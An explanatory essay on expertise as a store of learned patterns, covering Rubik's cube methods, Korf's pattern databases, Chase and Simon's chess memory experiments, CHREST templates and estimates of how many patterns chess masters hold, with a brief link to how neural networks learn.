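# Human expertise as a large store of learned patterns, and what it suggests about neural networks

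## What it means to know a skill by patterns or by procedure

Expertise is the ability to reliably perform far better than most people in a field such as chess, firefighting or medicine. Psychologists have studied it since at least 1894, when Alfred Binet, the French pioneer of intelligence testing, published a study of people who play chess blindfolded. Much of the later work also used chess, where tournament results measure each player's strength. Studies repeatedly find that strong players looking at a new position recognise arrangements from earlier games, together with moves that tend to suit them. On this account, a large part of skill is a store of remembered patterns, and general methods of reasoning matter less than experts' own explanations suggest. A similar question now arises about neural networks, which are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following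 steps that a programmer wrote. A network that plays chess well may have stored many cases, found a general method, or done some of each.

A person can hold roughly seven separate items in short-term memory, and only for seconds. Long-term memory stores what the person has learned and can recall later. A chunk is a group of elements stored in long-term memory and recognised as one unit, so it takes up one place in short-term memory instead of several. For example, someone who hears the digits 1, 9, 4, 6 as a year has one item to remember instead of four. A student who was also a distance runner practised hearing strings of digits as running times for at least 230 hours, and went from repeating seven digits to repeating almost 80.

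A pattern library is all the patterns that an expert or a network has stored, with the responses attached to them. A compact procedure is a short set of general steps that handles every case of a task without storing the cases. For example, a child who knows the procedure for long multiplication can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The child also needs the times tables, which are a small pattern library, so even this skill uses both forms. A heuristic is a simple cue or rule that predicts the right answer in some cases without carrying out the full correct method. "Put your rooks on open files" is a chess heuristic, but following it loses in some positions.

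### The Rubik's cube

Rubik's cube shows the difference well because one can count both the sequences a solver has memorised and the turns the solver makes. The puzzle has six rotating faces and about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, and the goal is to make every face a single colour. Speedcubers, who solve it against the clock, call a memorised series of turns an "algorithm", which is slightly misleading. *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube* (Krakauer, Kardeş and Grochow, 2025) describes these sequences as "pattern–action rules". The solver sees a certain configuration and carries out the turns that go with it, so each sequence is an entry in a pattern library.

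The beginner's method for the Rubik's Cube requires learning only about six sequences of turns. *A Demigod's Number for the Rubik's Cube*, by Merino and Subercaseaux, describes the method in seven steps. The solver places the first four edge pieces by eye, then uses one sequence for the corners of the first layer and another for the edges of the middle layer. The last layer takes four steps, each with its own sequence of 6, 7, 8 or 14 turns, which the solver repeats until the step is complete, three times at most. Because of this repetition, the last layer alone can take 105 turns. The paper gives 205 turns as the limit for a complete solve, although the limits it lists for the separate steps add up to 265.

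Most competitive Rubik's Cube solvers use a method called CFOP, named after its stages: cross, first two layers, orientation of the last layer, and permutation of the last layer. The first two layers take about half of the solving time, and many people solve them from a general understanding of how the pieces move, without set sequences. Solvers do the last layer entirely from memory, using one of 57 sequences to turn its top colours upward and then one of 21 others to move the pieces into place.

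Speedcubers usually quote averages of about 135 turns for the beginner's method and 54 for CFOP. *CubeTR* (2021), a paper on a program that learns to solve the cube, reports higher averages of 186 and 107 turns, from computer runs of the two methods on 100 scrambled cubes. A program that carries out every stage mechanically probably wastes turns that a person saves by planning, which may explain some of the gap. CFOP's larger library saves roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the turns, but its solutions are still far from the shortest, since any position can be solved in 20 turns or fewer. When Merino and Subercaseaux ran a fast solving program on 500,000 random positions, its solutions averaged 18.3 turns.

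A solver can orient the last layer of a Rubik's cube with two, ten or 57 memorised sequences. A solver who knows more of them stops less often to identify the case.

| Sequences memorised for orienting the last layer | Most looks needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 57 | 1 |

One of the larger sets, ZBLL, has 493 sequences and finishes the last layer in one go if its edge pieces already face the right way. According to Krakauer and colleagues, solvers' repertoires run from a few dozen sequences to several hundred, and online catalogues list thousands. But telling 493 cases apart takes time, and even leading solvers who use ZBLL visibly pause before the last step. People who solve the cube blindfolded, who must also memorise the scramble, typically keep to a smaller repertoire.

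Even full CFOP depends heavily on procedure as well as memorized sequences. The last layer can be in 216 states of orientation and, ignoring a final turn of the top face, 72 states of arrangement, which makes 216 × 72 = 15,552 combinations. Many of them are the same case seen from another side, but a solver who wanted one ready answer for each distinct case would still need thousands. The 78 sequences cover everything because the procedure splits the problem in two, with the solver handling orientation first, then arrangement.

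Krakauer and colleagues also offer a rough formula for how much memorised sequences help. It assumes that each turn brings the cube one step nearer to the solution with probability *p*, and otherwise takes it one step further away. The expected number of turns is about 20 / (2*p* − 1), where 20 is the most turns that any position requires. A perfect solver has *p* = 1. The averages that speedcubers quote correspond to a *p* of about 0.57 for the beginner's method and 0.69 for CFOP. No real solve is a random walk of this kind, since a memorised sequence disturbs finished parts of the cube before it restores them. But the model shows why sequences help so much, since someone who could see only the effect of the next turn could hardly tell whether it helped.

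Computers make the same exchange, and in their case we can calculate how much time it saves. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) describes the first program to find shortest solutions for randomly scrambled cubes. The program searches through possible sequences of turns, consulting a table that gives, for every arrangement of the eight corner pieces, the number of turns needed to solve the corners alone. The whole cube needs at least that many turns, so the program can drop any sequence that is bound to be too long. Two more tables do the same for the edge pieces. With 82 megabytes of tables, a search to 18 turns took less than four weeks on Korf's workstation. The same search would have taken more than 250 years with only a simple estimate in place of the tables.

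Korf proposed that the work of such a search follows

*t* ≈ *n* / *m*,

where *t* is the number of positions the program generates, *n* the number of positions the puzzle has, and *m* the number of entries in the tables. Doubling the storage should halve the search. For Korf's 173 million entries the formula predicts about 250 billion positions, and the program generated 353 billion on average, a factor of 1.4 more. Grumser (2022), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, found that the relation still held with nearly a terabyte of tables. The parallel with human solvers is not exact: Korf's tables shorten the hunt for a solution and leave its length alone, while a speedcuber's sequences cut down both the looking and the turning. In both cases, however, the ability to solve any scrambled cube can take the form of a small store and much work or a large store and little.

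### Description length

The number of stored items is a poor measure of how much a method contains. Korf's corner table has 88,179,840 entries, but anyone who knows the rules of the puzzle can rebuild it exactly from a few lines of instructions. The instructions are to start from the solved cube, try every turn, record each new arrangement of the corners with the number of turns it took to reach, and continue until no new arrangements appear.

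The description length of a method is the length of the shortest statement from which a reader could work out the response to every case. The corner table has a small description length, as does any list whose entries follow from a rule. In a telephone directory, nothing about a name determines the number beside it, so the shortest such statement is about as long as the directory itself.

A short description can be useless in practice. The rules of chess, plus an instruction to follow every continuation to the end of the game and choose the best, completely describe perfect play in a few pages, but no computer could finish the calculation. The speedcuber has a milder version of this problem. A search program could regenerate all 78 sequences from the rules of the cube, but nobody can run that search in their head during a ten-second solve, so the solver memorises the results.

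We can prove that a list has a short description by producing one, but we usually can't prove that it has none, because no general method exists for finding the shortest description of an arbitrary list.

### De Groot's puzzle

Between 1938 and 1943 Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychology student, showed chess players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. He expected masters to choose better moves and to calculate deeper. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), the English version of his 1946 dissertation, compares five grandmasters with five "experts" (strong players below master level) on the same position. Four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did. But the grandmasters' longest lines averaged 6.8 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), against 6.6 for the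 experts. The grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 different first moves and the experts 3.4, and they mentioned 35.0 moves in all against 30.8. Ten players and one position are weak evidence about depth of search, and *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) found that masters did look slightly deeper on average, but such a small difference hardly explains why the grandmasters chose so much better.

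De Groot attributed the grandmaster's advantage to experience. The grandmaster saw almost at once what the position was about and where to look, and so applied the same amount of calculation to better candidate moves. A further test, in which players saw a position for a few seconds and then reconstructed it from memory, supported this explanation.

This explanation brings together three claims that need separate evidence:

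1. Experts store many patterns.
2. The patterns do the work.
3. No compact procedure would do as well.

Memory tests can provide direct evidence about whether experts store many patterns. Such tests are unnecessary for speedcubers, because they can recite the patterns they have learned.

It is harder to show that experts' skill comes from their stored patterns, because a large store might be a by-product of long practice. In a 2020 online survey of 1,385 speedcubers, nearly all of those who averaged under ten seconds knew at least 100 sequences of moves. But people who practise more also turn faster and pause less, and the survey cannot separate these effects from the effect of knowing more sequences. A more informative test is to give experts either too little time to calculate or a problem that their stored patterns do not fit, and see which harms their performance more.

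The claim that no compact procedure would do as well is more about the task than the expert. A person may do from memory what a short rule would do equally well, and never find out. Whether the claim is true also depends on what "as well" means. It is false if the standard is restoring any scrambled cube, since six sequences are enough. It is much more plausible if the standard is restoring the cube in ten seconds, because the beginner's method would then require more than 13 turns a second without a pause. For chess, the standard has to include a limit on calculation, because without one, perfect play can be described in a few pages and the claim is false. Even with that limit, one good short procedure would refute the claim, while failed attempts to write one can only make it more likely.

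## How chess experts store and recognise patterns

De Groot asked chess players to rebuild a briefly seen position from memory, and this became the standard test of what players have stored. His grandmaster placed 93 per cent of the pieces correctly after seeing the position for two to five seconds, while the weakest player managed about half. A middle-game position has around 25 pieces, and nobody can hold 25 separate items in short-term memory, so the grandmaster must have remembered groups of pieces. De Groot had no objective way to tell where one group ended and the next began, but William Chase and Herbert Simon, two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, found one by timing the pauses between pieces as players placed them.

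### Chase and Simon's experiment

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a class A player (a strong club player, two grades below master) and a beginner. They took positions from published games between good players. Half were middle games with 24 to 26 pieces, and half were endgames with 12 to 15. They also made eight random positions by scattering the pieces from real positions over the board.

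Each player did two tasks. In the recall task, the player saw a position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory, with further five-second views until it was right. In the copy task, the player copied a position that stayed on a second board to the left, looking at it as often as necessary. Video recordings gave the time between placing one piece and the next to a tenth of a second.

After one view of a middle game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. The differences were smaller for endgames, where they placed about eight, seven and four. De Groot's masters had placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25, and Chase and Simon's master complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable" or were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon then tried nine quieter positions from a book of puzzles, and recall rose to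 81 per cent for the master, 49 for the class A player and 33 for the beginner. The master recognised four of these nine games, always within a second, but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83 per cent against 79), so remembering particular games explains little of the master's advantage.

The master's advantage disappeared on the random boards. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master recalled the fewest pieces, about two compared with the beginner's three. A generally better memory would have helped the master on these boards too. The result became a standard example in psychology textbooks.

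Chase and Simon first looked for the boundaries between chunks in the copy task, where an observer can see when the player looks back at the original. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces that a player placed without looking back nearly always followed one another within two seconds, while a new glance took about three. They then treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks in the recall task, where there are no glances to observe.

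To check the boundary, they recorded whether each piece was related to the one before it. They counted five relations: one piece attacks the other, one defends the other, they stand on adjacent squares, they share a colour, or they are the same kind of piece. Consecutive pieces on the same side of a boundary were almost always related, while those on opposite sides were related at a rate much closer to chance.

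| Pair of pieces | Share with none of the five relations |
|---|---|
| Copied in the same glance | 3% |
| Recalled within two seconds of each other | 3% |
| Copied in different glances | 20% |
| Recalled more than two seconds apart | 26% |
| Picked at random from the position | 32% |

The master's chunks were mostly of a few familiar types. Of 77 chunks from 14 positions, 60 contained a chain of pawns, a castled king (the king tucked into a corner behind its pawns) or a cluster of pieces of one colour. Some chunks grouped pieces by their purpose. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in these positions, and in 11 of them at least two of the attackers were in the same chunk. Often the only direct relation between these attackers was that they were aimed at the same king.

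Two results did not fit the theory well. First, the master recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 for the class A player and 5.3 for the beginner, which should not happen if everyone's short-term memory has the same capacity. Chase and Simon had expected the master's chunks to be larger but no more numerous, and the master's first chunk was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces in the middle games against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Second, the relations between pieces within a chunk followed nearly the same pattern for all three players, with correlations above 0.9. If a beginner's chunks resemble a master's, it is unclear how much chess knowledge is needed to form them.

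Three people is a small sample, but others have since replicated the main finding many times. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) lists similar results for experts in Go, bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball.

### The small advantage on random boards

Stronger players recall even random chess positions slightly better than weaker players do, contrary to Chase and Simon's 1973 result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for three to ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by luck about once in 600 times. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. Most of the others had also reported no significant difference, because they tested too few players to detect such a small one.

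The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, compared with about five pieces on real positions. Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results, and masters are rated about 2,200 or higher. Stronger players do not seem to get the extra piece by guessing more freely. In one experiment where players saw positions for five seconds, masters put an average of 1.0 pieces on wrong squares, compared with 3.1 for players just below master level and 3.4 for class A players.

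Chunking theory predicts a small advantage of this kind. A random board will sometimes contain two or three pieces that happen to stand as they often do in real games, and a player with more stored chunks will recognise more of these arrangements. A better grasp of strategy is a less plausible explanation, since a random board has no strategy in it. Gobet and Simon mention that part of the effect could also come from masters knowing the board itself better, since they are better than novices at saying whether a square is white or black when they hear only its name.

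In another experiment, the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma tested what happens as positions gradually become less familiar. He read out the moves of games to players who could not see a board. After 15 moves, masters knew almost perfectly where the pieces stood, even in games made up of random legal moves. When the random moves could also be illegal, they got less than 20 per cent right. By move 25, their score had dropped to 60 per cent for random legal games but stayed close to 90 per cent for real games. Legal moves break up the starting arrangement slowly, so masters can still recognise chunks for a while.

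### How a program recognises chunks

Simon and his colleagues wrote their theory as a series of computer programs, so they had to specify exactly what happens during those five seconds. The first program, EPAM (around 1960), simulated people learning lists of words and syllables. MAPP (1973) applied the same mechanism to chess, and Fernand Gobet and Simon extended it in the 1990s with CHREST.

All three programs use a discrimination net, a tree of tests that sorts an input to the stored chunk it matches. Botanists identify plants with a similar kind of key, in which each answer leads to another question until one species is left. In CHREST, each test checks the next piece and its square. One chunk might be a white king on g2, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g3 and h4, where the letter gives the column and the number the row. CHREST could reach this chunk by following the branch for the king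 on g2, then the one for the rook on e1, and so on until no further branch fits.

Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, describe how CHREST looks at a position and rebuilds it:

1. The simulated eye fixes on a square, and the program takes in every piece up to two squares away.
2. It sorts these pieces through the net until it reaches a stored chunk.
3. It places a pointer to the chunk in short-term memory, which takes 50 milliseconds. A pointer is a label that tells the program where in long-term memory the chunk is, so even a large chunk takes up only one place. Short-term memory holds three pointers. A new one pushes out the oldest, except that the largest chunk stays until the program finds a larger one.
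4. The eye moves on. If possible, it goes to a square that could extend the largest chunk, which the program finds by following a branch below that chunk in the net. Otherwise it goes to a conspicuous piece, follows a line of attack or defence, or visits a part of the board it has not yet seen.
5. When the view ends, the program follows its pointers and puts the pieces of each chunk on the empty board. If two chunks place different pieces on the same square, it prefers the placement that comes up more often.

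CHREST builds its net by scanning several thousand positions from masters' games. When a stored chunk fits the board but lacks some of the pieces, the program adds to it, which takes two seconds. When the chunk conflicts with the board, the program creates a new node, which takes eight. The eight seconds come from experiments on how people learn words, and the limit of three chunks from research on visual memory, so nobody chose these values to fit the chess results. Because a new chunk takes eight seconds to learn, five seconds is a useful length of time: what a player recalls depends almost entirely on what was already in memory.

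The program makes mistakes because it may recognise a chunk after testing only some of its pieces and then put the rest where they usually stand, even if they are elsewhere on this board. Human players also fill gaps by putting pieces where they usually stand. According to de Groot, someone who had not seen the board would get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right by setting out the average position from master games.

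CHREST has also predicted a result in advance. Two critics, Vicente and Wang, argued that the usual random boards are not really random, since each still has one white king and at most eight black pawns. They expected the masters' advantage to vanish if every piece was equally likely to appear. Simulations with CHREST predicted that a smaller advantage would remain. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) recounts that Gobet and Andrew Waters ran the experiment in 2003 and found an advantage close to the predicted size.

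### What the first version could not explain

MAPP put down the same groups of pieces as human players, and it recalled more than a class A player but less than a master. Its more serious problem was that it kept the position in short-term memory. If a five-second view leaves only a few pointers there, any later task that fills short-term memory should erase them.

In 1976 Neil Charness tested this by making players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the board, sometimes with another task to do in the meantime. They recalled only 6 to 8 per cent less. Even looking for the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce their recall. Other experimenters showed players several boards in a row and asked them to rebuild them all. Most players could rebuild four or five with reasonable accuracy. One player, who had trained for this and linked each board to a world champion, rebuilt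 up to nine and put back as many as 160 pieces, far more than a handful of small chunks could hold.

In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon repeated the copy and recall tasks on a computer. The two-second boundary held up well, but the masters' chunks were substantially larger than in 1973, and the largest had 17 pieces. Gobet and Simon attribute the difference to the wooden pieces used in the earlier study. A hand can hold only about six, so a player partway through a large chunk had to reach for more, and the pause made one chunk look like two. This would also explain why the master in the 1973 study seemed to recall too many chunks. It may not be the whole explanation, because Chase and Simon reported the same results when players named the pieces aloud or wrote them on a diagram.

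Large chunks would help explain the interference results, since a player would need to hold only one in memory per board. But a player who relied on fixed chunks of 17 pieces would need an enormous number of them. The same four pieces may stand on the same squares in thousands of games, while an exact arrangement of 17 hardly ever comes up twice.

### Templates

Gobet and Simon proposed the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that can quickly be filled with details of the current position. CHREST makes templates from chunks of at least five pieces. It adds a slot when more than three nodes below the chunk in the net concern the same square or the same kind of piece, which suggests that this detail varies from game to game while the core stays the same. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while creating a new node takes eight seconds.

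Gobet and Simon print one of the templates that CHREST learned. It shows a position typical of the King's Indian Defence, a common opening.

| Part of the template | Contents |
|---|---|
| Core, White | Pawns on c4, e4, f3, g2 and h2, bishop on e3, knight on c3 |
| Core, Black | Pawns on c6, d6, f7 and g6, knight on c5, bishop on g7 |
| Filled slots | White king on g1, white rook on e1, white bishop on f1, black knight on d7, black pawn on b7 |
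| Empty slots | The squares c3, c5, d4, e3, e5 and f7, a further white knight, a further black bishop |

The program has 13 pieces as soon as it recognises the core. Filling the five slots takes another 1.25 seconds and brings the total to 18. Short-term memory holds all 18 under one pointer, which leaves two places free for the rest of the board. With fixed chunks, the program would need a separate chunk for each combination of details. Even if each of the five pieces could stand on only three different squares, that would take 3⁵ = 243 chunks in place of one template.

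A template therefore involves more than memorising. Its core is an entry in a pattern library, but its slots work like a small general procedure, since they can record positions that the player has never seen. The first of the three claims, that experts store many patterns, still holds, but some of those patterns have variable parts.

After ten seconds, CHREST's largest net recalled 84 per cent of a real position with its slots and 64.5 per cent with them switched off. Human masters averaged 92 per cent, so even the version with slots falls somewhat short of them. Without slots, recall stayed at about the same level from two seconds to ten, because short-term memory was already full and there had been hardly any time to learn anything new. It improved only with longer views, to 81 per cent at 20 seconds and 99 per cent at a minute.

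Templates also explain most of the results that MAPP could not. One pointer can bring back most of a position, so a player can keep a pointer for each of several boards, or spend eight seconds building a new path to a template in long-term memory. In the experiments with several boards, players remembered the first and last boards best, which suggests that they used both methods. Gobet admits that the account is incomplete. In some experiments, players recovered positions that should have dropped out of short-term memory, and the 1998 version of CHREST had no mechanism for this.

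If templates come from openings that a player has studied, the player should recall positions from other openings less well. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) cites an experiment by Merim Bilalić and colleagues in which players who specialised in particular openings recalled positions from those openings much better than positions from others. The difference was equal to one standard deviation in skill.

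### Views of one second to one minute

The most detailed test of CHREST varied how long players could look at a position. Gobet and Simon tested 20 players: five masters, eight "experts" (the grade just below master) and seven class A players. The players saw real and random positions on a screen for between 1 and 60 seconds and rebuilt them with a mouse. Masters saw no real positions for longer than ten seconds, because by then they could rebuild them almost perfectly.

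The results roughly follow the curve

*P* = 100 − *B*e^(−*c*(*t* − 1)),

where *P* is the percentage of pieces in the right place after a view of *t* seconds. After one second the player has 100 − *B* per cent right, and *c* is the rate at which the player picks up the remaining pieces. Dividing 0.69 by *c* gives the time it takes to halve the number of missing pieces, which is easier to picture.

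| Players | Real positions: right after 1 second | Real positions: time to halve the missing pieces | Random boards: right after 1 second | Random boards: time to halve the missing pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 25% | 21 seconds | 9% | 116 seconds |
| Experts | 34% | 9 seconds | 15% | 58 seconds |
| Masters | 71% | 1.6 seconds | 19% | 39 seconds |

After one second, a master knows about as much of a real position as an expert does after ten. The values for masters on real positions are the least certain, because masters came close to their maximum after about three seconds, leaving little further improvement to fit the curve to. On random boards, even masters had only about two thirds of the pieces right after a full minute.

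This experiment also cleared up the puzzle about the number of chunks. On real positions, all three groups recalled 3 to 3.5 chunks on average, but the stronger players' chunks were larger. The largest chunks averaged 14.5 pieces for masters, 12.3 for experts and 7.6 for class A players. Chase and Simon had expected this result in 1973.

Gobet and Simon compared the players with three versions of CHREST, which had nets of different sizes. They had chosen the sizes so that each version would roughly match one group's recall after five seconds, so the match at five seconds proves little. The other viewing times are a better test, and the program reproduced the shape of the recall curves well. The master version was too slow at the start, with 55 per cent recall after one second against the masters' 71. The class A version made fewer mistakes than the class A players, probably because people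 often guess when they are unsure where a piece goes, and CHREST does not.

### Long-term working memory

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a different explanation in 1995. They started from people such as the runner who learned to repeat almost 80 digits. These people prepare a retrieval structure, a fixed set of cues that they can attach new material to. Roman orators did something similar when they memorised a speech by imagining its parts at places along a familiar route. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that experts use such structures to put new information straight into long-term memory, and they called the result long-term working memory. On this view, a chess master has a mental board with 64 squares and can quickly attach a piece to any of them.

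This explains why interruptions do so little damage, since the position is no longer in short-term memory. There is also some direct evidence from a test in which Ericsson and William Oliver asked an expert-level player to memorise a 40-move game without seeing a board, then named squares at random and asked what stood on them. The player was right more than 95 per cent of the time and took about two seconds per square, compared with one second when the board was in view. In another test the player memorised two positions, and soon took about one second per question when the questions covered one board and then the other, but 1.9 seconds when they alternated between the boards. Ericsson took this as a sign that the player had a single mental board, which could hold only one position at a time.

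Gobet replies that switching between two templates would cause the same delay, and points out that nobody tested this player on random boards. That test matters because a mental board should hold a piece on any square, whether or not the arrangement makes sense, so masters should do very well on random boards. They get only about a third of the pieces right after seeing the board for five seconds. They should also recall endgames perfectly, since there are so few pieces, but Chase and Simon's master placed only about eight of the 12 to 15 pieces correctly. One could reply that masters attach whole patterns to the mental board instead of single pieces. Gobet accepts that this version fits the results better, but it explains them mostly by pattern recognition.

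Gobet helped devise template theory, so this verdict comes from an opponent. The same caution applies to his attempt to implement long-term working memory theory as a program. The program's recall ranged from 10 to 100 per cent for both real and random positions, depending on its settings. Gobet and colleagues conclude that the theory is too vague for any result to refute, though they accept that Ericsson and Kintsch may have had a different program in mind. The two theories also have much in common. Template theory's idea of quickly filled slots comes from research on digit memory, and the main difference is that a template's slots become available only after the player has recognised a familiar type of position.

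### Concepts as well as patterns

CHREST stores where pieces tend to stand, but not what purpose they serve there. Chess players often talk about plans and weaknesses, and several psychologists believe that this kind of knowledge helps players remember positions. David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang gave 79 players a recall test and a written test of chess knowledge, and asked how much they had played. Players who knew more about openings and strategy recalled more, even after Lane and Chang accounted for experience.

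*Knowledge is (still) power*, a Psychonomic Society article about this study, explains the idea with the "bad bishop", a bishop that can't move freely because its own side's pawns stand on squares of its colour. Two positions can both have a bad bishop without sharing any arrangement of pieces. A player who knows the concept can use it to understand either position, but CHREST would detect no pattern in common between them.

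The study leaves room for doubt, because hours of play are a poor measure of how many patterns someone has stored. A player who reads books on strategy also sees many positions from master games, and may learn more patterns per hour than someone who only plays. Other experiments suggest that concepts help directly. Nancy Cooke and colleagues found that players recalled a position better when they heard a general description of it before seeing the board than when they heard it afterwards. Template theory can explain this too, since the description could lead players to the right template and leave them more time to fill its slots. This explanation requires that players can reach templates through ideas as well as through the look of the board.

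Skilled players can sort positions by idea when asked to. In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2026) showed 51 players 15 diagrams, each containing a tactical theme such as a fork (one piece attacks two others at once) or a pin (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one). For every pair of diagrams, the players judged whether both had the same theme. Experts and intermediate players grouped the diagrams similarly, mostly by theme, while the novices' groups mixed themes. The results are weaker evidence of how players remember positions, because the instructions told them what to look for. Bilalić and Gobet had made the same objection to an earlier sorting study, and the researchers who ran it replied that novices could not sort by idea even when told to.

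In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) also examined how much chess knowledge it takes to form a chunk. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. Everyone saw the same position several times and rebuilt it after each view. A group of pieces counted as a chunk if the person placed them together, in any order and regardless of timing, on both the first and second attempts. These chunks accounted for about 60 per cent of the differences between people in how well they recalled a different position, while chunks identified from pauses accounted for 15 per cent.

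Non-players also formed chunks. Neighbouring pieces in their chunks had nearly as many of Chase and Simon's five relations as those in the players' chunks (2.7 against 2.8), a difference that could be due to chance. People who don't know chess can still see that two pieces are black, or that three pawns stand in a row. So Chase and Simon's evidence about relations shows that people remember pieces in groups, but not that chess knowledge formed the groups.

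Gong and colleagues found that players' chunks contained twice as many attack and defence relations as non-players' chunks. On real positions, the players' largest chunks averaged 4.6 pieces and the non-players' averaged 2.6, but this difference mostly disappeared on random boards. Players also recalled more chunks (2.7 against 1.0), although CHREST predicts roughly equal numbers. The method may exaggerate this gap because it ignores any group that a person did not repeat on the second attempt.

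Among the rated players, those with larger chunks tended to have higher ratings. The size of the largest chunk accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in rating, and the other measures, including the number of pieces recalled, explained no significant further variation. That figure is only approximate, because there were just 25 players and none were masters. It also leaves most of the difference in playing strength unexplained, and we can't tell from a correlation whether larger chunks help people to play better or simply come from having played more.

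## How many patterns an expert holds

A recall test shows which patterns a player found on one board, but not how many others the player has stored. Asking players doesn't help much either. When chess masters describe afterwards how they saw a position, they often talk about its opening or the main plans, but almost never mention groups of pieces that attack or defend one another. *Expert Chess Memory* suggests that masters may find these groups too obvious to notice, and may have no names for many of them. Psychologists have therefore estimated how many patterns a player would need to perform as masters do. Their estimates range from 2,500 to 300,000, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as one pattern.

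### The figure of 50,000

Most writers who give a number say 50,000. The figure goes back to a 1973 paper in which Simon and Kevin Gilmartin described MAPP, the early chess memory program. MAPP had learned only about a thousand patterns, and its recall fell short of a master's. Simon and Gilmartin estimated that it would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match the master, which later authors shortened to 50,000. Because the range spans a factor of ten, a fairer midpoint would be about 32,000, roughly three times the bottom of the range and a third of the top.

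To extrapolate, Simon and Gilmartin had to assume that a master remembers a board the same way MAPP does, but with more patterns. They treated the same group of pieces on different squares as different patterns. They also had to assume how often the patterns MAPP lacked occur in real games, since a rare pattern adds less to recall than a common one.

The number of patterns an expert needs also depends on the size of short-term memory. According to *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998), the original chunking theory allowed about seven chunks in short-term memory, so a master could rebuild a board of 25 pieces from chunks of three or four pieces each. CHREST allows only three chunks, so each would need to hold more than eight pieces, and larger fixed chunks require a bigger library of patterns.

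Simon's group also noted that 50,000 is about the size of an educated person's vocabulary. The comparison shows that people can store that many items, but it doesn't show that chess players store that many patterns.

Learning speed hardly limits how many chunks an expert can hold. At eight seconds per chunk, learning 50,000 chunks takes 111 hours. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) recounts that Simon and Chase thought reaching master strength takes 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice. Even 10,000 hours would be enough to learn 4.5 million chunks at that rate.

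### The sizes of CHREST's nets

Gobet and Simon gave the CHREST model nets of 500, 10,000 and 300,000 nodes to imitate class A players, experts and masters. Each node holds a chunk. The net grows 20-fold from class A players to experts, whose average rating was about 240 points higher, and another 30-fold from experts to masters, whose average rating was about 380 points higher still.

Gobet and Simon chose these sizes to match each group's recall after five seconds, so the numbers are settings of a model. The smallest is hard to take literally, because CHREST learns 500 chunks in little more than an hour, and becoming a strong club player takes far longer. Perhaps the program uses its chunks better than people do, or perhaps club players know many patterns that don't help in a five-second test. Either way, the master's 300,000 may also be wrong by a large factor.

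### Memorised opening moves

Chess players also memorise openings, the first moves of the game. The evidence here comes from real games instead of recall tests. Philippe Chassy and Gobet analysed 76,562 games from 2008 between players rated 1600 to 2399 in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*. A commercial chess program compared each game with a tree of known opening moves and identified the player who left the tree first. Chassy and Gobet assumed that this player knew all the moves up to that point.

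Masters left the tree after 18 half-moves on average, and the weakest group after 14. To turn these depths into a number of moves, Chassy and Gobet imagined a player who prepares one answer to each of the opponent's likely moves, and they assumed that there are always three.

When the player is White, the first half-move is a single prepared move. The opponent has three replies, and the player needs one answer to each. Each answer again allows three replies, so the numbers of moves at successive half-moves are 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 27 and so on, up to 3⁹ = 19,683 at the eighteenth. They add up to 39,364. When the player is Black, the opponent moves first, so the numbers are 3, 3, 9, 9 and so on, ending with 19,683 twice. These add up to 59,046, and the two repertoires together contain 98,410 moves.

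| Players | Average depth in half-moves | Moves to learn if the opponent has two replies | Moves to learn if the opponent has three replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class B (1600–1799) | 14.3 | 889 | 10,930 |
| Class A (1800–1999) | 15.6 | 1,785 | 32,800 |
| Candidate masters (2000–2199) | 16.7 | 2,553 | 59,044 |
| Masters (2200–2399) | 18.0 | 3,577 | 98,410 |

For class A players with two replies, Chassy and Gobet print 2,297, but their own rule gives 1,785.

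The often-quoted figure of 100,000 moves, rounded from 98,410, depends mostly on the assumption that a master prepares for three replies by the opponent each time. With two replies, a master needs only 3,577 moves. Earlier work by de Groot, Gobet and Riekent Jongman had put the number of replies at two, but Chassy and Gobet thought this was now too low because computers have shown that many moves once thought bad are playable. A player who wanted to know two moves to play in every position, against two replies each time, would have to learn over a million. Depth matters almost as much, since two extra half-moves would triple the 98,410.

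The total of 98,410 also includes the opponent's moves. Only 39,364 are moves that the player would have to make, and the rest are the situations that call for those moves. The smaller number is therefore a better count of patterns with responses attached.

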